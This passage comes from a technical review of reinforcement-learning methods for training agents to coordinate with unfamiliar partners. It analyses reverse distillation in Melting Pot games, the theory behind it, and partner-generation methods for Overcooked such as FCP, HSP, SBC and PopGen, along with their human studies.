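which is positive whenever Δ is between 0 and 1/n. The learner's favourite now has a probability below 1/n in the stand-in's policy, so the stand-in must prefer something else. In chicken, with P* at 0.7 and Δ at 0.1, the formula gives a rise of at least 0.03. The actual rise is from 0.08 to 0.18.

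### Which way the reverse step goes

The proof starts with a stand-in that is indifferent between the actions, whereas BiDist starts with a copy of the learner. When the stand-in starts as a copy, raising the divergence can strengthen the preference it copied from the learner instead of replacing it.

The last layer of a policy network gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of action a, its probability is e^z(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. Hinton and colleagues showed that when a copy imitates a teacher, the slope of the mismatch with respect to each of the copy's logits is the copy's probability minus the teacher's (at the usual softmax setting). They measured the mismatch by cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the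 copy, so the slope is the same. A forward step moves against the slope and a reverse step along it. In a reverse step, the logit of each action therefore changes in proportion to

Q(a) − P(a).

Let the learner play dove with probability 0.7. The table shows what a reverse step does to stand-ins with different starting points.

| Stand-in's probability of dove | KL divergence | Q − P for dove | Repeated reverse steps lead to |
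|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.20 | always hawk |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.10 | always hawk |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.20 | always dove |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | +0.29 | always dove |

The divergence is lowest at 0.7, and the reverse step moves the stand-in further from that point on whichever side it starts. A stand-in at 0.6 moves down past 0.5 and comes to prefer hawk. One at 0.9 moves up and still prefers dove, even though its divergence from the learner rises as intended, from 0.15 to 0.78 and beyond.

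Feng and colleagues also argue that even when the starting point isn't indifferent, some update exists that both raises the divergence and changes the preference. That is true here, since a jump from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise the divergence from 0.15 to 1.03. But training moves in small steps along the slope, and at 0.9 the slope leads away from 0.1.

The reverse step can push the stand-in towards either action, depending on how the learner has changed since the last forward step. Suppose the forward step made an exact copy of the learner. If the learner's probability of playing dove has since risen from 0.6 to 0.7, the copy is still at 0.6, and the reverse step pushes it towards hawk. If the learner's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, the copy is still at 0.9, and the reverse step pushes it further towards dove. BiDist therefore tends to produce a new preference when the learner's existing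 preference is getting stronger. When that preference is getting weaker, the stand-in exaggerates it.

The learning rates are another difficulty. If each phase were a single plain gradient step on the logits, the forward step would remove far more of the difference than the reverse step added, and the stand-in would stay close to the learner. A real network may not follow this arithmetic exactly, because it uses the same weights for every observation, so an update for one observation also changes its choices at others. Feng and colleagues show a stand-in whose favourite action changed, so reversal can work. They could have measured how often it does by counting the observations for which the learner and the stand-in prefer different actions.

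### A bound borrowed from image labelling

Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better results with unseen teammates. They adapt a theorem that Sener and Savarese proved in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which studied how to choose which images in a large collection to label. A classifier that is right about one image should be nearly right about very similar ones, so the labelled set should include an image close to each unlabelled one.

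In the version for games, observations take the place of images and the right action takes the place of the label. The *loss* is the distance between the policy's probabilities and a list with 1 for the right action and 0 for the rest. If dove is right and the policy plays it with probability y, the loss is √2 × (1 − y). The theorem assumes that the loss is zero for every observation in training and that every test observation lies within a distance δ of some training observation. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

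average test loss ≤ δλ(1 + L|A|) + √(L² × ln(1/γ) / 2n).

Here λ is the most the policy's output can change per unit change in the observation, L is the largest possible loss, |A| is the number of actions and n is the number of samples. A smaller δ makes the bound smaller. Feng and colleagues argue that the reverse step reduces δ by showing the learner situations that self-play never produces.

*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* calls zero training error "not an entirely realistic assumption", though good image classifiers come close. In chicken it can be impossible. Suppose half of the training partners are committed hawks, half are committed doves, and the learner cannot yet tell them apart. The right action is dove with the hawks and hawk with the doves. A policy that plays dove with probability y has a loss of √2 × (1 − y) with the hawks and √2 × y with the doves. The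 average loss is √2/2, about 0.71, for every y. Training cannot reduce it, because the same observation has two right answers.

The distance δ also does not measure the change that BiDist is designed to prepare for. If all the training partners are doves and all the test partners are hawks, the observations at the start of the game are identical, so δ is zero. Yet a learner that always plays hawk has zero loss in training and the largest possible loss in the test.

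Memory partly answers both problems. If an observation includes everything the agent remembers, games with hawks begin to look different from games with doves after the first encounter. Practice with hawkish stand-ins then gives the agent memories close to those it will have in the test. The learner's network has a memory, so this is a reasonable account of how BiDist could help. But it applies only once the partner has revealed something, and each remembered history must still have one right action.

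The proof also has a gap. Its first part bounds the loss measured against actions the policy itself chooses. A later step replaces these with the right actions, using Hoeffding's inequality to justify the change. That inequality limits how far an average over random samples is likely to be from its expected value, but it doesn't relate two different expected values. For example, a policy that always plays hawk where dove is right has zero loss against its own choice and a loss of √2 against the right one, however many samples there are.

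A simpler bound avoids the gap by assuming that the nearest training observation always has the same right action as the test observation. The policy plays that action perfectly in training, and its probabilities can change by at most λδ between the two observations, so the loss is at most λδ. This assumption can fail after a preference shift, when a familiar-looking situation requires a different action.

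The value of λ also contains a smaller mistake. Feng and colleagues, like the work on image labelling, state that the softmax function can change its output by at most √(|A| − 1)/|A| per unit of change in the logits. For two actions this is ½, which is correct, but for three it is about 0.471, which is too low. If three actions have probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, raising the first logit by a tiny amount ε and lowering the second by ε moves the logits a distance of √2 × ε and the probabilities a distance of 0.499 × √2 × ε. The ratio is 0.499, and it approaches ½ as the third probability approaches zero. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the ratio never exceeds ½ for any number of actions. Using ½ repairs this part of the theorem and, with eight actions, makes λ about 50% larger.

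Even if the theorem were fully repaired, it would not show that reversal is better than other sources of variety, because adding any new partner to training, including a random one, can only reduce δ or leave it unchanged. The evidence for pushing stand-ins away from the learner must therefore come from the experiments.

### Results on five games

Feng and colleagues tested BiDist on five Melting Pot games: the two-player versions of chicken and pure coordination, the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Coins, and Coop Mining, in which players can mine iron alone or earn more by mining gold together. They compared it with MAPPO, OPRE, ranked policy memory, a form of population play that draws old policies 30% of the time, and RandNet, which passes an agent's view through a randomly changing filter so that the agent learns to ignore irrelevant visual details.

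They report the average return of the focal players, scaled separately in each scenario:

score = (return − lowest return of any method) / (highest return − lowest return).

The worst of the six methods therefore scores 0 and the best scores 1. The table shows the range of scores across the first five scenarios of each game. It leaves out RandNet, which scored 0 in 23 of the 25 scenarios.

| Game | MAPPO | OPRE | Population play | Ranked memory | BiDist |
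|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 0.32–0.67 | 0.03–0.86 | 0.43–0.81 | 0.65–0.80 | 1.00 |
| Coop Mining | 0.00–0.79 | 0.52–0.93 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.02–0.37 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.60–0.72 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.36–0.59 | 0.48–0.52 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.73–0.97 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.21–0.86 | 0.09–0.88 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.60–0.89 | 0.00–0.29 | 0.52–0.92 | 0.56–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |

BiDist had the highest score in 22 of the 25 scenarios and came close in the other three. Practising with old policies evidently helps in some games and hurts in others. In chicken, both methods that do this scored below plain MAPPO in all five scenarios, but in pure coordination one of them, ranked policy memory, beat MAPPO in all five.

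One possible reason is that old policies in chicken tend to lean only slightly towards hawk or dove, so practising with them teaches the learner that its partner's behaviour hardly matters. Another is that games with unskilled partners take time away from learning to play well. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and they conflict with the earlier study of ranked policy memory, in which the method beat MAPPO in every scenario, including those for chicken. That study used the eight-player version of chicken and trained for 200 million frames. The training curves Feng and colleagues publish for pure coordination end at 10 million steps, and Agapiou and colleagues trained their Melting Pot baselines for a billion.

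The scaling makes it hard to judge how large BiDist's advantage is. If the worst method earns 10 points in a scenario, MAPPO earns 70 and BiDist earns 100, MAPPO's score is 0.67. It is also 0.67 if the three earn 100, 102 and 103. RandNet usually sets the bottom of the scale, and Feng and colleagues suspect that it may not have learned meaningful policies. A failed method at the bottom tends to raise the other methods' scores, as random play did for the Melting Pot baselines in Coins. A score of 1.00 means only that no other method in the comparison did better. Without an exploiter trained on each scenario, nobody can tell how close BiDist comes to a best response.

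Each result is an average over ten test games from each of three training runs, and the table of scores doesn't show how much the runs varied. Raw returns appear only in graphs, and only for pure coordination, where the scale goes up to 15 in the conference version. The first five scenarios are only half of those available for two-player chicken.

The chicken scores raise a further doubt about why BiDist did best. The scenarios differ in their partners, and some partners call for opposite replies, so an agent with a fixed habit should do well in some scenarios and badly in others. Yet in all five, ranked policy memory scored between 0.48 and 0.52 and BiDist scored highest. A difference in general skill would produce this pattern more naturally than a difference in how well agents handle hawks. For example, an agent that collects items faster fits in more encounters with any partner. BiDist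 may well make agents better at responding to partners, but these scores would look much the same if it mainly helped them learn the game sooner.

### Taking the method apart

In the most direct test of reversal, Feng and colleagues kept the rest of BiDist but replaced the reverse step with other ways of disturbing the stand-in: raising its entropy, making it choose at random, and adding noise. In pure coordination, the reverse step, which raises the KL divergence, gave the best returns, followed by noise, with entropy and random choice behind.

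They also plotted the stand-in's action probabilities under each treatment. Of the eight available actions, the learner preferred action 6. With KL divergence, the stand-in came to prefer action 2. With the other three treatments, it did not acquire a new preference, though noise made actions 4 and 5 more likely. The plot confirms that reversal can create a new preference, which entropy cannot do, but it is a single illustration. The returns also do not show that the new preference caused the improvement, because the stand-ins could have differed in how well they still played.

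Feng and colleagues then removed parts of the method, again in pure coordination:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full BiDist | Best |
| Forward steps only | About level with ranked policy memory, with slight overfitting |
| Neither forward nor reverse steps | Much worse than full BiDist |
| Stand-ins control every player | Much worse than full BiDist |

In the second row, one network that imitates the learner with a delay did about as well as a library of saved policies sorted by score. Feng and colleagues suggest that the copy is imperfect and that its errors add useful variety. Alternatively, the library may add little in this game beyond what any slightly outdated partner would provide. The copy takes much less storage than the library, and it can be smaller than the learner. Performance held up when the researchers halved the width of the copy's hidden layers but fell when they reduced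 it further.

They did not test reverse steps without forward steps, which would have shown whether the stand-in must keep returning to the learner's behaviour to stay useful. The results for different intervals between changes of direction offer a hint. Of the six intervals tried, from 1 to 40 iterations, 5 and 10 worked best, and 1 was clearly worse. With an interval of 1, the copy has almost no time to differ from the learner before the reverse step, and if the two match exactly, the reverse step has no direction in which to push.

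Feng and colleagues also mapped the agents' joint action probabilities in pure coordination, chicken and Coop Mining using t-SNE, which places similar data points near one another in a flat picture. MAPPO's points formed tight clusters. The points from ranked policy memory spread around those clusters, and BiDist's covered the same areas and formed new clusters elsewhere. BiDist therefore produced unfamiliar combinations of actions, but the maps cannot show whether those combinations resemble anything a competent stranger would do.

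### From a different step to a different strategy

In the plain matrix game, a partner that stops preferring dove must prefer hawk or be indifferent. But in Melting Pot, the actions are single steps, turns and beam shots, and a player becomes a hawk or a dove only through the items it collects.

If the learner sees a green item straight ahead and prefers to step forward, a reversed stand-in might prefer to turn left. That satisfies the definition of a preference shift, but the stand-in becomes a hawk only if it then collects red items. If it collects nothing, its starting inventory makes it count as a coin-tosser. Reversing individual steps can thus recreate the same indifference between strategies that makes entropy unsuitable.

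The new action doesn't depend on the stand-in's interests either. If a stand-in starts out indifferent, repeated reverse steps lead it to the action that the *learner* is least likely to take, since Q(a) − P(a) is largest for that action. The action may be rare because it belongs to another strategy or because it is useless, such as firing the beam at an empty wall.

The small reverse learning rate offers some protection. A small push leaves the stand-in's choice unchanged where the learner strongly prefers one action, as when only one path leads forward. It can reverse the choice where the learner has almost no preference, perhaps between a red and a green item at equal distances. The stand-in could then change its preferred colour and still move around competently. But the new preference would be weak. If a small push takes a partner in the matrix game from playing dove 52% of the time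 to 48%, playing dove against it now earns only 0.08 points more than playing hawk. A larger push would make the stand-in play hawk more consistently, but with a greater risk of impairing its movement.

Melting Pot's designers avoided this trade-off by rewarding a test bot directly for collecting items of one colour. Such a bot can become both skilled and committed. However, this method requires someone to know in advance which preferences matter, while BiDist does not.

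That independence is limited, because the stand-in is pushed away from whatever the learner's training favoured, so its preference still depends on that training. In a pure coordination game with three colours, each treated as a single action, a learner might choose them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the stand-in starts out indifferent, repeated reverse steps make it choose the third colour, and the learner may never practise with a partner committed to the second. A training run that gave the learner different preferences would leave a different gap in its practice.

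Partners that react to the learner pose a related problem. Suppose the learner plays dove 70% of the time and the stand-in 60% of the time, whatever their partners have just done. The reverse step then changes the stand-in's logits in the same way whether its partner has just played hawk or dove. It can turn the stand-in into a committed hawk, but not into a retaliator that plays dove until someone plays hawk against it.

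Once the learner begins to react to its partners, however, reversal can create a new kind of partner. A learner that expects a partner to repeat its last action will play dove after the partner plays hawk, and hawk after the partner plays dove. Reversing both responses gives a stand-in that copies its partner's last action. This is tit-for-tat, one of the partners in Melting Pot's chicken scenarios.

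## Overcooked: partners who want different things

A reversed stand-in avoids what the learner would do, but it has no goal of its own. Another way to make an unfamiliar partner is to train it to pursue a different goal well, as Melting Pot does with its test bots. Researchers have used this idea to make training partners for the cooking game Overcooked. People can learn the game in a few minutes, so researchers can also test the resulting agents with human teammates.

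### Two chefs in a small kitchen

The research version of Overcooked simplifies a commercial video game. Two chefs share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a chef can move one square, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make and serve a soup, the chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, fill a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both then receive the same reward. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), which uses these rules, notes that the game has become a common test of coordination with people and with new partners.

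The kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the walkway is a loop, so the chefs must agree to go clockwise or anticlockwise, like the walkers in the corridor. In Counter Circuit, they can carry onions around a long central counter or pass them across it. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can reach everything the recipe needs, so they have to pass things to each other. The chefs share the reward, so they have no conflict over who earns more, and their score depends heavily on how they divide the work.

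Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced Overcooked as a test. They trained agents by self-play and in populations, and trained a simple model to imitate human players. The agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The pattern was the same, though weaker, when the agents played with real people. The agents designed for the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

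### Partners from separate training runs

Imitating people requires recordings of people playing. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that needs none, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP). It uses self-play to train 32 agents that differ only in the random starting weights of their networks. It keeps three frozen copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when the agent reached half its final score, and one from the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies.

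Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the older copies add a range of skill levels. In the corridor, the chance that 32 runs all settle on the same side is about one in two billion, so the new agent would almost certainly meet both kinds of walker.

Without the older copies, the number of soups delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of human play, from 11.2 to 6.9 with unfamiliar self-play agents, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained agents. Much of the method's benefit in these kitchens therefore comes from variety in skill, which separate runs alone don't provide.

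Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online for the human study. Each person played 20 one-minute games with different agents, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soups on average across five kitchens. People also preferred the FCP agent to agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a human model.

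The recordings suggest why. In kitchens with two pots, people and the FCP agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one. The FCP agent also spent the most time moving, and one participant said that some partners seemed to get "stuck" until the participant moved out of their way.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP assumes a known, fixed reward. If people approach the task with other aims, FCP may produce poor partners for them.

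### Partners with hidden rewards

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes a kitchen where this happens. In Distant Tomato, the chefs can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomatoes take much more walking. A soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. When the researchers ran FCP in this kitchen, every partner in its pool cooked only onion soup. The final agent also cooked only onion soup, and it spoiled the soups of a partner who preferred tomatoes by adding onions to them.

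More self-play runs would not easily fix this. Suppose a tomato pair earns 80% of what an onion pair earns, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. If the partner chooses onions with probability p, choosing onions earns p and choosing tomatoes earns 0.8(1 − p), so self-play moves towards onions whenever p is above 0.44. An untrained chef wandering at random reaches the nearby onions far more often than the distant tomatoes, so p probably starts well above 0.44 in every run.

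Yu and colleagues' method, *hidden-utility self-play* (HSP), gives the two players in a training run different rewards. The partner, π_w, maximises a hidden reward R_w that only it can see. The other player, π_a, maximises the game's own reward R_t. Write J(π_a, π_w | R) for the expected return when reward R scores their play. Training looks for a pair in which each is a best response to the other under its own reward:

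J(π_a, π_w | R_w) ≥ J(π_a, π′ | R_w) and J(π_a, π_w | R_t) ≥ J(π′, π_w | R_t) for every policy π′.

The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where φₖ records whether event k has just happened, such as a chef picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The algorithm draws the weights at random. A high weight on tomatoes can produce a partner that cooks only tomato soup, and a negative weight on dishes can produce one that leaves the serving to its teammate.

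Yu and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses its actions from the current state is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every policy a best response, which is enough to prove the result. The proof doesn't show that training with random weights on events will produce useful partners.

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so HSP discards near-duplicates. It counts how often each event occurs in a partner's games and measures the difference between partners i and j as

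Σₖ cₖ × |count of event k for i − count of event k for j|,

where cₖ puts rare and common events on the same scale. It starts with one randomly chosen partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference between all pairs. Suppose the first partner pots 30 onions per game, a second pots 27 onions, and a third pots 24 tomatoes. If the scaling divides each count by the highest count for that event, the second partner differs from the first by 0.1 and the third by 2, so HSP adds the third.

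Yu and colleagues drew 36 hidden rewards and kept 18 of the resulting partners. They added 18 partners from *maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP), which trains a population on the game's own reward plus a bonus for varied actions. Keeping all 36 hidden-reward partners instead of 18 lowered scores in two of the three kitchens where they tried it.

### What hidden rewards changed

The first test used scripted partners with fixed habits, all different from the partners in HSP's pool. TrajDiv is another baseline that diversifies its pool, by favouring different courses of play. The table shows average rewards per game.

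| Kitchen and partner's habit | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, puts tomatoes in pots | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato, also delivers | 178 | 180 | 165 | 235 |
| Many Orders, puts tomatoes in pots | 283 | 226 | 259 | 318 |
| Counter Circuit, leaves onions on counters | 64 | 89 | 82 | 108 |
| Coordination Ring, leaves onions on counters | 109 | 124 | 117 | 121 |
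| Asymmetric Advantages, pots onions and delivers | 298 | 299 | 290 | 300 |

HSP's advantage is very large in Distant Tomato with the partner that only pots tomatoes, where the baselines had learned to cook onions. It disappears with a partner that pots onions and delivers soup, as any self-play agent would. This pattern fits the idea that the hidden rewards help by supplying missing preferences, and general skill alone would not explain it. But the researchers designed Distant Tomato to expose the problem, so the size of the gain there is little evidence of how often the problem arises.

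Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, one for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as highly as possible. The volunteers clearly preferred the HSP agent. According to the project page, those playing in Coordination Ring complained most about partners getting in the way. FCP and TrajDiv agents tended to wait beside a pot with a plate even when the human needed to get past, and only the HSP agent made way.

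Scores differed less once people were trying to score highly, perhaps because they adapted to the agent. The agents scored about the same in the two simplest kitchens, but HSP did better in Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, HSP teams scored 383 per game and the others between 317 and 324, largely because the baseline agents neglected the middle pot. In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent added a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes an average of 1.4 times per game, while the other agents never did. With people who preferred onions, HSP scored about as well as the others, so preparing for partners who prefer tomatoes did not obviously lower its scores.

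### Where the idea came from

HSP builds on *reward randomization*, a method for finding cooperative strategies that ordinary training misses, which Tang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021). In one of their stag hunts, two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter loses 10 and the hare hunter earns 3. They prove that with these payoffs, simple reward-driven learning from random starting points finds the stag equilibrium at most 16% of the time. If a lone stag hunter loses 100, the limit falls to 2%. They instead train agents in altered games with random payoffs, choose the strategies that do best in the original game, and fine-tune them there. If the payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each altered game has at least a 40%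 chance of producing stag hunters, so the chance that all ten of ten games fail to do so is at most 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Strategies learned in altered games also served as training partners for an adaptive agent. In Monster-Hunt, where two players must catch a monster together, this agent made about 21 joint catches per game with an unfamiliar cooperative partner. With a partner that only ate apples, it made about 3 and ate apples instead. Tang and colleagues had made sure that training covered the same broad strategies as the test.

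In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) varied how much agents care about one another by giving them random shares of one another's rewards in each training episode. Agents saw only a noisy version of these shares, so they had a reason to watch how a partner behaved to judge whether it was a friend. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with copies of themselves even after Baker removed all the sharing, and they defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. In chicken, however, sharing rewards cannot produce a committed hawk. Suppose a player's reward is 1 − t times its own payoff plus t times its partner's. With the Melting Pot payoffs, dove is always the better reply to a hawk when t is between 0 and 1, and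 it is also the better reply to a dove once t exceeds 2/3, so sharing can produce a committed dove. A committed hawk would require t to be below −2/3, meaning that the player benefits when its partner loses. Baker's main experiments used no such hostile preferences, though he reports that adding them in later trials made agents learn to track reputations more reliably.

### Making partners avoid a state

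HSP needs someone to list the events that a partner might care about. State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), the method introduced in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), needs no list. It picks a situation that has occurred in training and penalises partners for getting close to it. They still have to complete the task, so they must find another way to do it. If s is the state reached after an action and b is the blocked state, the partners' reward is

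original reward − α / (distance between s and b + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

SBC trains two policies together. The first receives the blocked state as an input and learns to work around it while playing with copies of itself. The second, the learner, never receives that input and always trains on the original reward. Half of the learner's partners are copies of itself, and half are copies of the first policy. A single extra network can thus act as many different partners, depending on which state is blocked.

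Blocking some states, such as the moment when a chef picks up a dish, would make the task nearly impossible. SBC estimates how much blocking each state lowers the return, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to e^(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 over training, so it chooses evenly at first and gradually avoids the states that would lower the return most. At the end, a state that lowers the return by 1 point when blocked is about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one that lowers it by 5.

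The main test paired agents from different runs of the same method. The baselines include self-play, FCP, MEP, and E3T, which mixes random actions into its partners' behaviour. GAMMA draws partners from a generative model of strategies, and CEC trains in many varied kitchens. The table shows average cross-play returns over ten runs per method.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
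|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| SBC | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

SBC did even better on a task in which four agents start at the centre of a grid and go to four different goals. They can divide up the goals in 24 ways. Self-play agents earned 990 with their own copies and 77 in cross-play. The best baseline, FCP, earned 236 in cross-play, and SBC earned 957.

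The blocked partners account for most of SBC's advantage. Without them, its return in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, close to that of plain self-play. Choosing blocked states evenly throughout training gave a return of 119. But SBC agents also earned 246 with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, compared with 158 for self-play agents, so they were better at the game as well as more flexible. The researchers tuned SBC separately for each environment but followed the official implementations of the earlier methods.

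In a study with 40 people, SBC scored highest in all five kitchens. Its agents had the fewest collisions with people per delivery, and people gave them the highest ratings for smooth teamwork.

Blocking a state usually changes only a small part of a partner's goal. In Overcooked, the blocked states mainly changed the chefs' paths and left onions and dishes accessible. This is useful in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen, where most of the difficulty is getting past each other. These standard kitchens offer no choice of soup, so the results do not show whether SBC would produce a partner that will only make tomato soup.

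### Partners written as programs

Partners can move differently and still follow the same strategy, as when two chefs take different routes but both only carry onions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks a language model to describe distinct ways of playing. The model writes more descriptions than needed, selects the best, and writes a Python program for each that controls a chef. Another model watches recordings of the program and judges whether it matches the description. If it doesn't, a separate step produces feedback for a new attempt. The learner then trains with the finished programs and practises most with the partners it handles worst.

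One of the baselines, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time and rewards each new one for doing well with its own copies but badly with the earlier partners. A new partner could do badly with earlier ones by sabotaging the game, so part of its training starts from situations reached with an earlier partner and then requires it to do well with its own copy. When *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only one to beat the average score with an expert human partner.

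Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents in four games, with four hand-written partners in each. The agent trained with PopGen's programs had the highest average return with 14 of the 16 partners. The two exceptions were in Overcooked:

| Partner's habit | PopGen | Self-play pool | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills pots | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Fills and starts pots | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
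| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

The last two partners never fetch onions, so the learner has to. Agents trained with self-play partners almost never fetched them. Teiletche and colleagues think this is because the self-play partners mostly carried onions themselves, so the learner had no reason to. Across 20 self-play policies, fetching onions and putting them in pots made up 80% of the steps completed.

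Those self-play partners also played poorly. Serving soup made up 0% of the completed steps, after rounding, for all 20. They could still earn rewards because this version of the game rewards intermediate steps as well as deliveries. The learners in this study trained on Overcooked for only 4 million steps, compared with 30 million for SBC and most of its baselines, so the comparison is partly between competent programs and agents that had not finished learning the game. PopGen's average lead over CoMeDi, 121 to 86, is also uncertain because results varied widely between the five runs. The researchers did not test their agents with people.

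In another experiment, they had the language model write either a program or a reward function from the same descriptions, then trained an agent on each reward function. The programs matched their descriptions in 66% of the recordings, while the trained agents matched theirs in only 43%. In all four games, learners also did better after practising with the programs than with the trained agents. Training a partner on a new goal evidently does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

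Every learner failed completely with at least one test partner when the pool had only one or two distinct partner programs. With three or more, the average return with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39.

### Choosing the test partners

The results of these studies all depend on the choice of test partners. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual choices are poor, because models of human play miss much of what people do and self-play agents resemble the partners that many methods already train with. *ZSC-Eval* instead generates test partners much as HSP generates training partners, by giving them rewards with random weights on events. It keeps the game's own reward as part of each partner's reward and limits the number of weighted events, so that partners still try to complete the task.

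*ZSC-Eval* selects partners whose best responses differ. It counts events while each best response plays and turns the counts into a list of numbers. It then measures the overall variety of a group by the determinant of the table of similarities between these lists. For two lists scaled to length 1 with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if both partners call for the same response and 1 if the responses have nothing in common. A chef that leaves onions on counters and one that leaves dishes there would count as very different under HSP's own selection rule, but as near-duplicates under *ZSC-Eval* if the best response to both is to ignore the clutter and cook.

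A test whose partners are built from random event weights may favour agents trained with partners built the same way, even if no partner appears in both training and testing. HSP has this advantage in *ZSC-Eval*, so testing with scripted or human partners is a useful check.

### High scores without cooperation

One chef can often do the whole job, so a human teammate can compensate for an unhelpful agent. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how often one player's action made the other's next step possible, as when one chef puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They called an exchange like this constructive if the item ended up in a delivered soup and neither player handed it back.

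They recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with agents trained by FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, another method based on a population of partners. In Forced Coordination, where the chefs must pass items, reward and constructive exchanges rose together, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where passing is optional, the correlation was only 0.19:

| Agent | Reward, optional | Exchanges, optional | Reward, required | Exchanges, required |
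|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 57 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 44 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 61 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 35 | 7.1 |

In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the exchanges that people started, compared with about 40% in Forced Coordination.

Putting an onion on the counter counts as an attempt to cooperate, though a person might just want to free their hands. Ignoring an onion may not be a mistake either, because another action might earn the team more. The count is still useful for checking whether an agent responds to its partner at all, because a high team score can hide the fact that it doesn't.

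The study also conflicts with the earlier results for HSP. Yu and colleagues found that their HSP agent was the best at passing onions across the counter in this kitchen. Biswas and colleagues paired an HSP agent with a scripted partner that kept putting onions there. The agent took none of them, and the team earned nothing. The two groups may have used differently trained agents, or the script may have created situations that rarely arise with people. In either case, a method that succeeds with one set of partners may still produce an agent that fails to recognise the same strategy in others.

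In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a small bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. The number of exchanges rose while task rewards stayed about the same.

### A new goal or a reversed action

In chicken, a hidden reward w for playing hawk, which can be positive or negative, can make the partner a committed hawk or a committed dove. With the Melting Pot payoffs, hawk earns 5 + w and dove earns 3 against a dove, while hawk earns w and dove earns 2 against a hawk. Hawk is therefore better against both if w is above 2, and dove is better against both if w is below −2. If the designer draws w uniformly between −5 and 5, 30% of the partners will be committed hawks and 30% committed doves, whatever the learner currently prefers. By contrast, the direction in which reverse distillation pushes the stand-in depends on the difference between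 the learner and its copy.

A partner with a new goal also has a reason to do everything the goal requires. A tomato-lover in Distant Tomato has to walk past the onions, collect three tomatoes and put them all in the same pot, whereas a reversed stand-in may only turn away from the onions.

Using goals takes more work, however, because someone has to choose the events. A preference that they leave out, such as always walking clockwise, can arise only by accident. Training also takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues trained each policy for 100 million steps, so 36 candidate partners take 3.6 billion steps before the learner starts. Reversal needs only one extra network and no list of events. SBC has both advantages and still gives its partners something to aim for, but they may differ mainly in the routes they take. PopGen can describe whole strategies directly, but only if a language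 model can produce sensible ones for the game.

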